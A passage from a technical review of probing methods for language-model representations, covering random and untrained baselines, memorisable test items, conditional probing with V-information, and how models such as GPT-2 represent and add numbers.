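| Dependencies | 80.9 | 90.3 | 94.0 | 72% | 68% |
| Relations | 55.8 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 69% | 58% |
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 | 68% | 62% |
| Entities | 92.3 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 44% | 38% |
| Semantic roles | 81.1 | 84.4 | 91.9 | 31% | 9% |
| Coreference | 89.9 | 90.7 | 92.9 | 27% | none |
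| Constituents | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 | 16% | 12% |

On average, random context recovers about half of the accuracy gain, well above the share in the original paper. Differences in scoring and in the mixture of layers probably explain part of this gap. Full ELMo gained 15.4 points on constituents and 16.0 on semantic roles in Tenney and colleagues' experiment, but the single trained layer in Voita and Titov's gained only 10.5 and 10.8. Random context helps little on these two tasks. Voita and Titov also trained the probe with a different loss function. Both overall percentages therefore depend on the experimental setup as well as on ELMo.

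Voita and Titov write that the random model gains at most half as much from context as the trained one. With the online code, this holds for compression ratios. In bits, the random layer saves more than half as much as the trained one on dependencies, relations and part of speech. On coreference, its code length is 65,000 bits, compared with 60,000 for layer 0, even though its accuracy is slightly higher. Random mixing makes the labels harder to learn from few examples on this task.

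Random context does well mostly on tasks that a few informative words can settle. Tenney and colleagues note that the word "caused" signals many cause-and-effect relations, and that adding a bag of words to the lexical baseline captured more than 70% of ELMo's gain on that task. The result for constituents is harder to explain. A trained convolutional layer that covers two words on either side matches full ELMo there, so the necessary information is nearby, yet the random layer recovers only 16% of the gain. The convolutional layer learns from the probing labels which neighbours matter and how to combine them, while the random layer mixes them in a fixed way that may suit this task badly.

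### What a word's vector reveals about its neighbours

A random recurrent layer adds a scrambled copy of the previous word's vector to each word's vector. If the word vectors are random, the probe has to learn separately what each word implies about the next one. If they come from a trained layer 0, "the", "a" and "this" probably share a direction, so the probe can learn the single rule that a noun often follows a determiner. Random context may therefore help the probe more with trained word vectors than with random ones.

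Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, measured how precisely a probe can identify nearby words from the trained models' vectors. Given the vector of one word, the probe predicted the word at a fixed distance from it, out of a vocabulary of 8,282. The probe had a single hidden layer of 64 units and 43,124 training examples.

| Vectors | Previous word (%) | Next word (%) | Two places away (%) | Three places away (%) |
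|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 0 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 34.9 | 33.7 | 15.9 | 10.1 |
| BERT-base, best layer for each | 51.2 | 62.3 | 24.2 | 14.7 |

Layer 0 scores above zero because some words have predictable neighbours, such as "the" after "of". The other rows probably understate what a probe can use, since a wrong answer may still have the same grammatical properties as the right word and would work as well in many probing tasks.

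Kunz and Kuhlmann therefore propose the context-only hypothesis, that the probe learns the syntactic task itself, using only the identities of neighbouring words. They want this hypothesis ruled out before anyone claims to have found linguistic structure in a model's vectors. They suggest that BERT might outperform ELMo in syntactic probing because it records the surrounding words more exactly, especially the immediate neighbours on either side.

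Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a random-context baseline cannot rule the hypothesis out, because a trained layer that beats a random one may contain syntax or may just store the neighbouring words in a form that is easier to read. This is a fair objection to treating the 17-point gap between Proj0 and ELMo as a measurement of syntax. Zhang and Bowman's results count against the simplest version of the objection, since their trained encoders were worse than untrained ones at identifying neighbours but still better at tagging. However, their neighbour test left out very common words such as "the", and Kunz and Kuhlmann tested no random encoders, so a better record of those common words could still explain part of the advantage.

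Tenney and colleagues' convolutional baseline measures how much a probe can gain from nearby words. A convolutional layer over ELMo's word vectors closed 72% of the average gap between those vectors and full ELMo when it included one word on either side, and 79% when it included two. The layer was trained on the probing labels, so the probe learned to use context without ELMo's upper layers.

This explanation is harder to apply to distant words. On dependencies, full ELMo scores only 7 points lower on pairs with eight words between them than on adjacent pairs. The convolutional layers and the random ELMo do best on nearby pairs, and their scores fall rapidly with distance. A random recurrent layer loses information about earlier words at a rate unrelated to their importance, whereas a trained one can learn to retain the subject of a sentence until its verb arrives. Retaining the grammatically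 relevant word across eight others is close to what people mean by representing syntax, though one could also call it a better memory for words.

### Test items that a probe can memorise

Random encoders may also score well because the test data are too easy. In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) examined 17 datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data, so a probe can memorise their labels.

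They describe their main filter as removing every test item that appears in the training data with only one label. They then compared BERT and RoBERTa with randomly initialised versions of the same networks. The table gives the results for BERT with a linear probe. The paper reports each accuracy after filtering and the percentage by which it fell, which together give the accuracy before filtering.

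| Dataset | Test items removed (%) | Trained BERT, before → after | Random BERT, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, web text | 89.7 | 94.4 → 79.7 | 63.5 → 25.9 |
| Entities, OntoNotes | 70.5 | 92.9 → 88.0 | 50.7 → 35.8 |
| Dependency labels, web text | 38.0 | 76.0 → 69.4 | 46.2 → 32.6 |
| Constituents, OntoNotes | 45.0 | 71.7 → 62.2 | 46.2 → 38.2 |
| Semantic roles, OntoNotes | 32.1 | 73.3 → 67.8 | 51.0 → 44.5 |
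| Whether a dependency exists, web text | 42.4 | 69.7 → 66.5 | 66.4 → 62.7 |

Removing memorisable test items widens the gap between trained and random BERT from 31 points to 54 on part of speech, and also widens it on entities and dependency labels. The random encoders lose more accuracy than the trained ones on 11 of the 17 datasets. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that memorisable items largely explain why trained and random encoders had looked alike, and that an ordinary probe can distinguish the two once those items are removed.

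These numbers don't support so broad a conclusion. The two versions of BERT were already far apart on most of these tasks before filtering. Filtering hardly changes the gap on constituents and semantic roles. The gap also stays below 4 points when the probe has to decide whether two words are linked at all, the task closest to recovering a tree. With a nonlinear probe, the filtered scores on that task are 79.3 and 72.7.

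The filter also has a problem. It removes 97.1% of the part-of-speech items in the Penn Treebank. If all of those words had only one label in the training data, a table of each word's most frequent tag would label them all correctly, but such a table scored only 89.9 in Zhang and Bowman's experiment, apparently with the same training sentences. The filter may instead have removed every item whose word and label occur together anywhere in the training data. That would leave only new words and familiar words with labels they never had in training. Memorising would then always give the wrong answer for the familiar words, so a random encoder would have to do badly on them.

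These random encoders are initialised as BERT and RoBERTa were before training, apparently with random word vectors too, whereas Tenney and colleagues' random ELMo kept its trained layer 0. The 54-point gap on part of speech may therefore come from BERT's word vectors, its upper layers or both. A trained layer 0 can help with a new word even without trained upper layers, especially in ELMo, which builds the vector from the spelling and can use an ending such as "-ed". Testing an ELMo with random upper layers on filtered data would show whether the learned context weights matter more when memorisation cannot help.

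### Nonsense sentences

Filtering leaves the meanings of the remaining words intact, and these can also help a probe predict a sentence's syntax tree. In "The chef cooked the soup", a probe could link "cooked" to "soup" because people cook soup, without any information about word order. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed such clues by testing probes on nonsense sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". Invented words replace the meaningful ones, while the grammatical form stays the same, as in "The blick dorfed the wugs".

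They trained syntactic probes, including the structural probe, on ordinary sentences and then tested them on the nonsense sentences. The probes recovered the trees less well for every language model tested, including BERT. In most cases the models still beat the baselines, but by a smaller margin. Some of the apparent syntax in the earlier scores therefore depended on familiar words.

The drop does not show how much of the original score came from word meaning, because invented words also make the input unfamiliar. BERT has to assemble each one from word pieces that rarely occur together, and its upper layers, which were trained on little such input, may fail to build a structure that they would have built correctly for ordinary words. The remaining lead is more informative because it cannot come from the knowledge that people cook soup, though it can still come from word endings and common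 words such as "the".

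## Part of speech beyond what the word itself reveals

To measure what ELMo's context layers add, Tenney and colleagues subtracted the word vectors' score from the full model's. This works well if the context layers keep all the information in the word vectors. But a deep layer may lose information about the word itself while it gains information about the neighbouring words, and the difference in scores then understates the gain.

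*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh et al., 2021) describes an extreme case. Suppose a layer records part of speech only for words whose part of speech is ambiguous out of context. Its vectors show whether "report" is a noun or a verb in a given sentence, but not the part of speech of "the" or "teacher". Most words in a text are unambiguous, so a probe on this layer would score far below a probe on the word vectors. Subtracting the word-vector score from the layer's score would then give a negative result, even though the layer contains exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

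### Usable information

The remedy is to compare a probe that receives only the baseline word vector B with one that receives B concatenated with R, the vector from the layer under study. Any improvement comes from R, and R is not penalized for lacking information that B already supplies.

Hewitt and colleagues measure the improvement in bits of V-information, a quantity from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). That paper starts from encrypted messages. In classical information theory, an encrypted message contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decipher it. V-information counts only what a limited reader can extract. Here V is a set of functions, such as all linear probes, and each function f in V turns a vector into a probability for every possible label. The uncertainty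 that remains about the label Y is

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ f(R)[Y] that any f in V achieves

where f(R)[Y] is the probability that f gives to the correct label. If the best probe always gives the correct tag a probability of 1/2, one bit of uncertainty remains. H_V(Y) is the uncertainty for a probe that receives no input and can only guess from how common each label is. The usable information in R, and the information that R adds to B, are then

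I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R)

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

The second formula needs V to contain functions that take two inputs, so Hewitt and colleagues extended the theory to cover them. They require V to also contain functions that ignore either input. Linear probes meet this condition because a probe can set all its weights for R to zero. An extra input therefore never increases the remaining uncertainty, so the information that R adds is never negative.

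The best function in V is unknown, but training a probe approximates it, because the usual training loss is the average of −log f(R)[Y]. The probe's loss on held-out data then estimates the remaining uncertainty. Conditional probing trains two probes, one on B alone and one on B and R together. The first probe receives zeros in place of R so that both probes have the same size.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each word is either a noun or a verb and that the two are equally common.

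| What the probe receives | Uncertainty left (bits) | Usable information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0 |
| Word vector B | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Layer vector R | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| B and R | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Plain subtraction gives 0.55 − 0.60 = −0.05 bits, as if the layer had only lost information. Conditioning gives 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 bits, so the layer does add something to the word. The two results differ by 0.15 bits, which is how much B would still add for a probe that already had R (0.45 − 0.30). This holds in general:

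I_V(R → Y | B) = [I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y)] + I_V(B → Y | R)

The last term measures what has become harder to read in R than it was in B. It cannot be negative, so conditioning never gives a smaller result than subtraction, apart from errors in training the probes.

### The deep layers of ELMo and RoBERTa

Probes predict part of speech less accurately from ELMo's second layer than from its first. In their work on control tasks, Hewitt and Liang suspected that this might be because a probe can recognise the word less easily from the second, but they left the question open. Conditioning on the word vectors tests this explanation directly.

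Hewitt and colleagues probed ELMo's two context layers and RoBERTa-base's twelve layers, using each model's own layer 0 as the baseline. V was the set of linear probes. The properties, all tested on English text, were part of speech (in a coarse set of 17 tags and in a finer English set), each word's grammatical relation to its head, named entities, and sentence sentiment.

For ELMo on the coarse tags, subtraction gives the first layer 0.20 bits and the second 0.16. Conditioning gives 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the gap between the layers came from the second layer's loss of information about the word. On the finer tags, the gap shrinks from 0.04 bits to 0.01. On grammatical relations, it shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.13, so the first layer does seem to add more than the second.

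The change is clearer in RoBERTa, which has more layers over which to lose information about the word's identity. The next table shows the gains for the coarse tags, calculated from the published uncertainties. Layer 0 alone leaves 0.336 bits of uncertainty about the tag.

| RoBERTa layer | Left by this layer alone (bits) | Left by this layer and layer 0 (bits) | Gain by subtraction | Gain by conditioning |
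|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.191 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.219 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.207 | 0.227 |
| 11 | 0.154 | 0.111 | 0.182 | 0.224 |
| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.175 | 0.219 |

When measured by subtraction, the gain peaks at layer 4 and then falls by a fifth by layer 12. When measured by conditioning, it stays almost level from layer 4 to layer 11 and falls slightly at the end. The upper layers therefore keep nearly everything that context adds about part of speech, and lose mainly what the word itself reveals. Layer 0 would add only 0.004 bits to a probe with layer 1, but 0.045 bits to a probe with layer 12.

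Conditioning changes the results less for the other properties. Between its best layer and its last, RoBERTa's gain on grammatical relations falls by 14% with subtraction and 10% with conditioning. On named entities it falls by 11% and 10%, and on sentiment by 67% and 60%. The last layers do lose much of what context had added about sentiment, at least in a form that a linear probe can read.

Differences of a few thousandths of a bit are within the noise. For sentiment, adding layer 0 to a probe on layer 4 raised the remaining uncertainty from 0.545 to 0.549 bits, which could not happen if training always found the best function in V. The change for part of speech is about ten times as large, but it concerns few words. A probe on layer 0 alone tags 90.8% of words correctly. Between layer 4 and layer 12, accuracy falls from 97.6% to 96.9% for a probe on one layer alone, and from 97.7% to 97.5%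 for a probe that also has layer 0.

### What a sentence already contains

All these measurements assume that it makes sense to ask how much information about grammar a vector contains. Pimentel and colleagues, whose objection to control tasks came from the same paper, argued in 2020 that the question has a trivial answer. They define the amount of information as mutual information,

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

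where H(Y | R) is the uncertainty left for the best function of any kind, with no limit on its complexity. A real probe always leaves at least this much, so its loss gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound.

Mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality, which states that no computation on data can add information about something else:

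I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X) for any function g

BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S, so by the data processing inequality they cannot contain more information about the tags than S does. Probing them for syntax therefore cannot find more than S contains. If no two sentences produce the same vectors, one can also compute S from the vectors, so by the same inequality the vectors contain exactly as much information about the tags as S does.

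The argument assumes that different sentences always produce different vectors. Pimentel and colleagues defended this assumption because there are only countably many sentences but a continuous space of vectors, so the probability that two sentences share a vector is practically zero. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) have since proved it for transformer language models in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, and found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. Their proof covers both random starting weights and trained weights. An untrained transformer's vectors therefore have exactly as much mutual information with the tags as a trained one's, so mutual information cannot measure what training contributed.

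The claim needs a small correction for models that read from left to right. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that a word's vector in such a model depends only on the text up to that word. The vector for "report" in "They report the news" has no information about "the news", so only the whole series of vectors is equivalent to the sentence.

### BERT's gain over a word's own vector

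Pimentel and colleagues still wanted to compare contextual vectors with a simpler baseline. Their control function c takes a contextual vector, works out which word it belongs to, and replaces it with a fixed vector for that word. The gain is the difference in information:

gain = I(Y; R) − I(Y; c(R)) = H(Y | c(R)) − H(Y | R)

Since c(R) is a function of R, adding c(R) gives a perfect probe on R no new information. The gain then equals the conditional information I(Y; R | c(R)), so subtraction and conditioning give the same result. They differ only when the probe is limited and cannot recover the word from R. Hewitt and colleagues point out that Pimentel and colleagues estimate the gain by ordinary subtraction, using one probe on R and another on c(R).

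With perfect probes, the gain is also the same for every model that meets the assumption, because it measures a property of the language: how much the rest of the sentence reveals about a word's tag beyond what the word itself reveals.

Pimentel and colleagues tested a multilingual version of BERT on eleven languages. For each estimate, they trained 50 neural network probes with varying numbers of layers and kept the one that did best on validation data. One baseline gave each word its fastText vector. The other, called one-hot, gave each word a vector that started random and was updated as the probe trained, so its only information about a word came from the probe's labels. The table gives BERT's estimated gains in bits.

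| Language | Labelled training words | Part of speech: over fastText | over one-hot | Grammatical relation: over fastText | over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 1.10 |
| English | 203,762 | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −0.06 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
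| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Basque | 72,869 | −0.06 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −0.13 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −0.11 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.27 |
| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.00 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.76 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.87 |

(The word counts are for part of speech, and those for grammatical relations are slightly lower.)

BERT beats fastText on part of speech in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most of the information needed to tag a word is in the word itself, and that part of speech is a poor choice for studying what contextual vectors contain. BERT is ahead on grammatical relations in every language, but its largest lead, in English, is 12% of the labels' total uncertainty.

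That percentage understates the contribution of context. English relation labels have a total uncertainty of 4.48 bits. The fastText probe reduces this to 1.00 bit and BERT reduces it to 0.45, so BERT removes 55% of the uncertainty that fastText leaves. For English part of speech, the same calculation gives 41%. Static vectors supply most of the information, and context removes about half of the remaining uncertainty.

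The choice of baseline matters even more. In theory, fastText and one-hot vectors contain the same information, because each identifies the word. But in Tamil the one-hot probe leaves 1.57 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, while the fastText probe leaves 0.47. With so few labelled words, many test words are new to the probe, and fastText helps by placing them near words the probe was trained on. FastText gains 1.10 bits over one-hot vectors without using context, more than BERT's 0.99, so BERT's gain over that baseline need not come from context.

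Even in English, some of BERT's gain over one-hot vectors seems to have nothing to do with context. Pimentel and colleagues estimate that 0.26 bits of uncertainty about the tag remain once the word is known, so context can add at most that much. BERT's measured gain is 0.41 bits. The 0.26-bit estimate is probably somewhat too low, as they say, but we would expect the excess if BERT, like fastText, helps the probe with words that are missing from its labelled training data.

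Perfect probes could not produce the negative gains over fastText. In Turkish, the BERT probe leaves 0.36 bits of uncertainty about part of speech, and the fastText probe leaves 0.23. BERT's vector determines the word, and therefore the fastText vector, but a probe trained on 37,769 words apparently cannot learn the conversion. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative numbers to this kind of problem. A conditional probe would avoid most of it, because it would receive the fastText vector directly and could ignore BERT's if that did not help. With such a probe, BERT might well turn out to add something in Turkish too.

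### Whether ease of extraction matters

The two papers draw opposite conclusions from the data-processing argument. Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a probe that learns a task and a representation that encodes it. They argue that researchers should use the best probe available, since a weaker one only underestimates the information, and that a perfect probe would reveal facts about the language but none about the model. Hewitt and colleagues conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing to measure. Giving every sentence its own number would preserve as much mutual information as BERT's vectors do, but nobody could use the numbers to tag words without looking up the sentences. In their view, BERT is useful because, like decryption, it makes information easier to extract.

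Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, which narrows the disagreement, and they recommend that future research define ease of extraction rigorously. They knew of no attempt to do so, except possibly V-information, and doubted whether anyone could define it well. They argue that the number of layers in a probe is not a good measure, because a network with a single hidden layer can represent any function if the layer is large enough.

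V-information only partly resolves this. The researcher must choose V, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately do not say which choice is correct. Their finding that RoBERTa's upper layers lose information about the word applies to linear probes. A more powerful probe might still recognise the word at layer 12, and conditioning would then change little. V-information also does not measure how many labelled examples a probe needs, whereas Voita and Titov's code length does. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that researchers could combine conditioning with code length.

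However, ease of extraction has to matter when the question is what training contributed. If trained and untrained transformers have the same mutual information with every property of the input, they can differ only in how easy that information is to extract. Recent work tends to start from this distinction. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) calls information content and ease of extraction "different objects". *Before the Choice* (2026), on whether language models represent future outcomes, grants that hidden states contain no information absent from the input and asks how the model organises the information they do contain.

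### Context and training

Conditioning on layer 0 isolates the information that context adds, but it does not show which training task is responsible for it. It also excludes any information that the same training put into layer 0.

An untrained context layer can also add information, as Voita and Titov's random layer did for part of speech. Conditioning does not remove this effect and may enlarge it, since conditioning never gives a smaller result than subtraction. Hewitt and colleagues did not test an untrained model, so we cannot tell how much of the 0.22 bits that ELMo's first layer adds comes from its training and how much from its architecture.

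Their definition does allow a stricter test, because a probe can receive any number of baselines. Let U be the vector from an untrained copy of the context layer, placed on the same word vectors B. Then

I_V(R → Y | B, U) = H_V(Y | B, U) − H_V(Y | B, U, R)

measures what the trained layer adds for a probe that already has the word and a random mixture of its neighbours. The probe would need more labelled data to learn from three vectors at once. A positive result could still mean, as Kunz and Kuhlmann would object, that the trained layer records the neighbours in a more readable form.

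Conditional probing could also qualify the results for sentence encoders. Conneau and colleagues' inference-trained encoder did worse on tense than a plain average of its input fastText vectors. This suggests that inference training taught it nothing about tense, but the encoder may have learned something relevant, such as which verb belongs to the main clause, while losing some of the information in those vectors. A probe that received both the average and the encoder's vector would show whether the encoder had learned anything about tense that the average lacks.

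### Baselines taken from the input

The baseline can be something other than a layer of the model. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, applies conditional probing to Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs, so knowing the state of the board requires tracking these flips. Garg's baseline records which player placed a disc on each square but ignores the flips.

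When a linear probe labels each square black, white or empty, it is right 76.8% of the time from the baseline, 74.5% from the model's vectors and 76.7% from both, so the vectors add nothing to the baseline. When the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, the scores are 80.8%, 98.6% and 98.9%, a gain of 18 points over the baseline. The moves determine the board completely under either labelling, so the difference lies in what a linear probe can extract. A nonlinear probe succeeded with black and white, closing 45% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, which confirms how much the result depends on the probe family V.

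Garg also objects that the size of a conditional gain means little unless we know how large it could have been. In one experiment, small transformers learned to combine the results of simulated studies, and Garg then tested them on noisier data. The conditional gain for one quantity fell from 58% of its variance to 31%, but the most that a linear probe could gain from the complete input also fell, from 62% to 33%. The transformers therefore captured about 95% of the available gain both times.

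The same caution applies to comparisons between languages. Pimentel and colleagues roughly estimate that knowing a Turkish word leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about its part of speech, compared with 0.26 bits for an English word. So BERT could gain much less from context in Turkish than in English, even if it used the Turkish context perfectly.

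## Number knowledge: moving pretrained embeddings into a new network

DROP is a reading-comprehension test in which many questions require comparing, counting or adding the numbers in a paragraph. *Do NLP Models Know Numbers?* (Wallace, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined NAQANet, then the best model on DROP. NAQANet's F1 score was 49.2 on all validation questions, but 89.0 on those about which of two things is larger. The model has no component for representing a number's size, and it was trained only on questions and their answers. It therefore seemed to have learned how large numbers are from question answering.

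But NAQANet processes numbers in the same way as other words. It looks up a word's GloVe vector and concatenates it with the output of a small convolutional network (CNN) that processes the word's characters. If GloVe vectors already reflect the sizes of numbers, the model has much less to learn. Wallace and colleagues therefore probed these inputs, along with several other embeddings.

### Three probing tasks

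In the list task, an LSTM receives the embeddings of five numbers and picks the largest. The numbers are close in value, so rough estimates of their size are not enough. In the decoding task, a three-layer network receives one embedding and predicts the number's value. In the addition task, a similar network receives two embeddings and predicts the sum. The score for decoding and addition is the root-mean-square error, so lower is better.

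Wallace and colleagues used integers in three ranges (0 to 99, 0 to 999 and 0 to 9,999). For each range, they trained the probe on a random 80% of the integers, tested it on the rest, and averaged the scores over five such splits.

| Embeddings | Largest of five, 0–99 (%) | 0–999 (%) | 0–9,999 (%) | Decoding error, 0–999 | Addition error, 0–999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 16 | 23 | 21 | 292.9 | 410.3 |
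| Untrained character LSTM | 70 | 66 | 55 | 46.5 | 45.7 |
| Untrained character CNN | 97 | 87 | 84 | 9.7 | 14.4 |
| Word2Vec | 90 | 78 | 71 | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| GloVe | 90 | 78 | 72 | 13.8 | 16.5 |
| ELMo | 98 | 88 | 76 | 13.5 | 15.5 |
| BERT | 95 | 62 | 52 | 29.0 | 67.8 |
| NAQANet, GloVe and CNN | 91 | 81 | 72 | 14.2 | 11.3 |
| NAQANet without GloVe | 88 | 90 | 82 | 5.3 | 9.9 |

Random vectors do no better than guessing, which scores 20% on the list task, or than always answering with the average, which gives an error of 289 on decoding. A part-of-speech probe could memorise the tag of each random vector, but here the test numbers never occur in training, so memorisation doesn't help.

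### What was left for question answering to teach

GloVe reduces the decoding error from 293 to 14 without any training on questions, so NAQANet had good information about the size of numbers before it was trained on DROP.

The untrained CNN weakens the claim further. Its weights are random, but it still takes a number's digits as input. A probe trained on "340" and "127" has seen every digit of "347" in its place, so it can estimate what each digit contributes. The untrained network's error is 97% lower than that of random vectors, and it does better than GloVe on decoding. Much of the information comes from how we write numbers, so a probe can find it without GloVe or training on question answering.

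Training on DROP may still have improved the CNN. NAQANet without GloVe has a decoding error of 5.3, compared with 9.7 for the untrained CNN. On the list task, it does better than the untrained CNN for one range and worse for the other two. The comparison is rough because the two CNNs may differ in design. For example, Wallace and colleagues found that their own CNNs learned numbers much better when short numbers were padded on the left, which keeps the units digit in the same position, but they do not state which padding NAQANet used.

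Spelled-out numbers could have provided a better test, since "seventy-five" contains no digits. With words from "zero" to "ninety-nine", ELMo falls from 98% to 82% on the list task and BERT from 95% to 66%, while GloVe stays at 90%. NAQANet without GloVe scores 97%, which could be the best evidence that question answering taught something about the size of numbers, but the paper reports no result for an untrained CNN on these words.

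Answering the questions also takes more than knowing the size of numbers. NAQANet has to find the field goals in a paragraph, compare their lengths and pick one. The probes cannot show where that ability came from, because the list probe learns to compare from its own 100,000 training lists. Question answering may well have taught NAQANet to compare numbers, but there is little evidence that it taught the model their size.

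Another control shows that an embedding can contain a number's value and still be hard to learn from. Wallace and colleagues represented each number only by its logarithm, which determines the number exactly. Yet for numbers up to 9,999, the decoding error was 275.5, compared with 174.2 for GloVe.

### Periodic components in number embeddings

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied which form of number embedding helps a network add. The language model GPT-2-XL has a single token for every number from 0 to 520, so its embedding table has one row for each. Each column of these rows is a sequence of 521 values, which a Fourier transform rewrites as a sum of waves. A wave with period 10 repeats every ten numbers. In GPT-2-XL's table, the waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stand out.

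A wave with period 10 records a number's remainder modulo 10, which is its last digit. Take the two-dimensional embedding

e(n) = (cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10))

It puts the number n on a circle at an angle of 36n degrees, so 7, 17 and 27 are all at 252°. A network can find the last digit of a sum by adding the angles of the two numbers. For example, 5 is at 180° and 8 is at 288°. These add up to 468°, which is 108° after subtracting a full turn. That is the position of 3, the last digit of 13.

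The circle gives no information about the tens, but waves with long periods show roughly how large a number is. For 15 + 93, if the long-period waves place the sum between 104 and 112 and the period-10 wave gives a last digit of 8, the sum must be 108.

GPT-2-XL does use these waves. After fine-tuning on addition, it answered 99.74% of new questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 27.08% when Zhou and colleagues removed the short-period waves from the outputs of its attention and feed-forward layers, and to 5.94% when they removed the long-period waves instead. Other models work similarly. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a line, and rotate it to add. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the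 number embeddings of eight models from three families and found the same 63 strongest frequencies in all of them.

### Addition with and without pretrained embeddings

To find out what pretraining contributes, Zhou and colleagues trained networks on 27,400 questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, and tested them on 3,420 others.

| Network | Embedding table at the start | Other weights at the start | Correct sums (%) |
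|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | Pretrained | Pretrained | 99.74 |
| GPT-2-XL | Random | Random | 94.44 |
| GPT-2-small | Random | Random | 53.95 |
| GPT-2-small | Pretrained, frozen | Random | 100 |

The version of GPT-2-XL trained from scratch developed no strong short-period waves. It estimated the size of the sum, and its wrong answers were all within 2 of the right one. But this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the embeddings, because all of the other version's weights were pretrained, not just its embeddings.

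The last two rows better isolate the effect of the embeddings. Both use GPT-2-small, a 12-layer network, with every weight above the embedding table initialized randomly. From each of five random starts, the network with the pretrained table learned addition perfectly and much faster than the one without it.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found that a linear probe reads a number's last digit almost perfectly from the same GPT-2-small embedding table. This shows that the last digit is available to a network that takes these embeddings as input, but not whether the network will learn to use it. The transplant shows that the embeddings change what a new network learns from the same 27,400 questions.

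Subtracting the score of an untrained network would not reveal this effect alone. The most common sum, 260, is the answer for 0.4% of the possible pairs, so an untrained network would score close to zero with either embedding table. Training on addition then adds about 54 points with random embeddings and 100 with pretrained ones. In the four-cell design, this is a positive interaction of about 46 points, meaning that the pretrained embeddings make training more effective. The interaction for tense was negative, which suggested that embeddings and training supplied the same information.

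### What else the transplant changed

Zhou and colleagues also froze the pretrained embeddings in one version of GPT-2-small but trained the random embeddings in the other. Freezing alone could help, since it leaves fewer weights to fit to a small dataset, but they report no network with frozen random embeddings.

The random vectors in Wallace and colleagues' addition task do not fill this gap, because their test numbers were new to the probe. In Zhou and colleagues' test data, only the pairs of numbers are new. Each number occurs about 210 times in the training questions, so a network could learn which number a frozen random vector represents. An even better control would give each number the pretrained vector of another number, chosen at random, which would keep the scale and distribution of the vectors and destroy only their order.

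The pretrained table may also help at the output. GPT-2 normally uses one table both to look up input tokens and to score possible answers. If Zhou and colleagues kept this arrangement, their network received pretrained vectors for the sums as well as for the numbers to be added. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) found that splitting numbers into digits affected learning mainly through the output in small transformers trained on three-digit addition, which makes an output effect plausible here too. That experiment varied the tokens rather than the vectors, so it does not settle how the transplant works. Testing the pretrained table only at the input, and then only at the output, would show where it helps.

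The transplant also moves everything else in the table, so it cannot show that the periodic components themselves help. The evidence that they do is mostly indirect. The fine-tuned GPT-2-XL depends on such components, and the versions trained from scratch lack them. Fu and colleagues also cite a 2025 study, involving several of the same researchers, in which building periodic components directly into number embeddings improved the learning of arithmetic.

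### Periodic components without pretraining

Zhou and colleagues call pretraining crucial for this way of adding. Later results from Fu and colleagues narrow that claim. They trained transformers from random weights on addition alone, and the outcome depended on how the numbers were split into tokens.

When every number and every sum was a single token, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the embeddings varied with the optimiser and the random start, and probes for remainders performed near chance. When numbers had up to nine digits and were split into groups of three digits, the networks developed strong waves, and the probes recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

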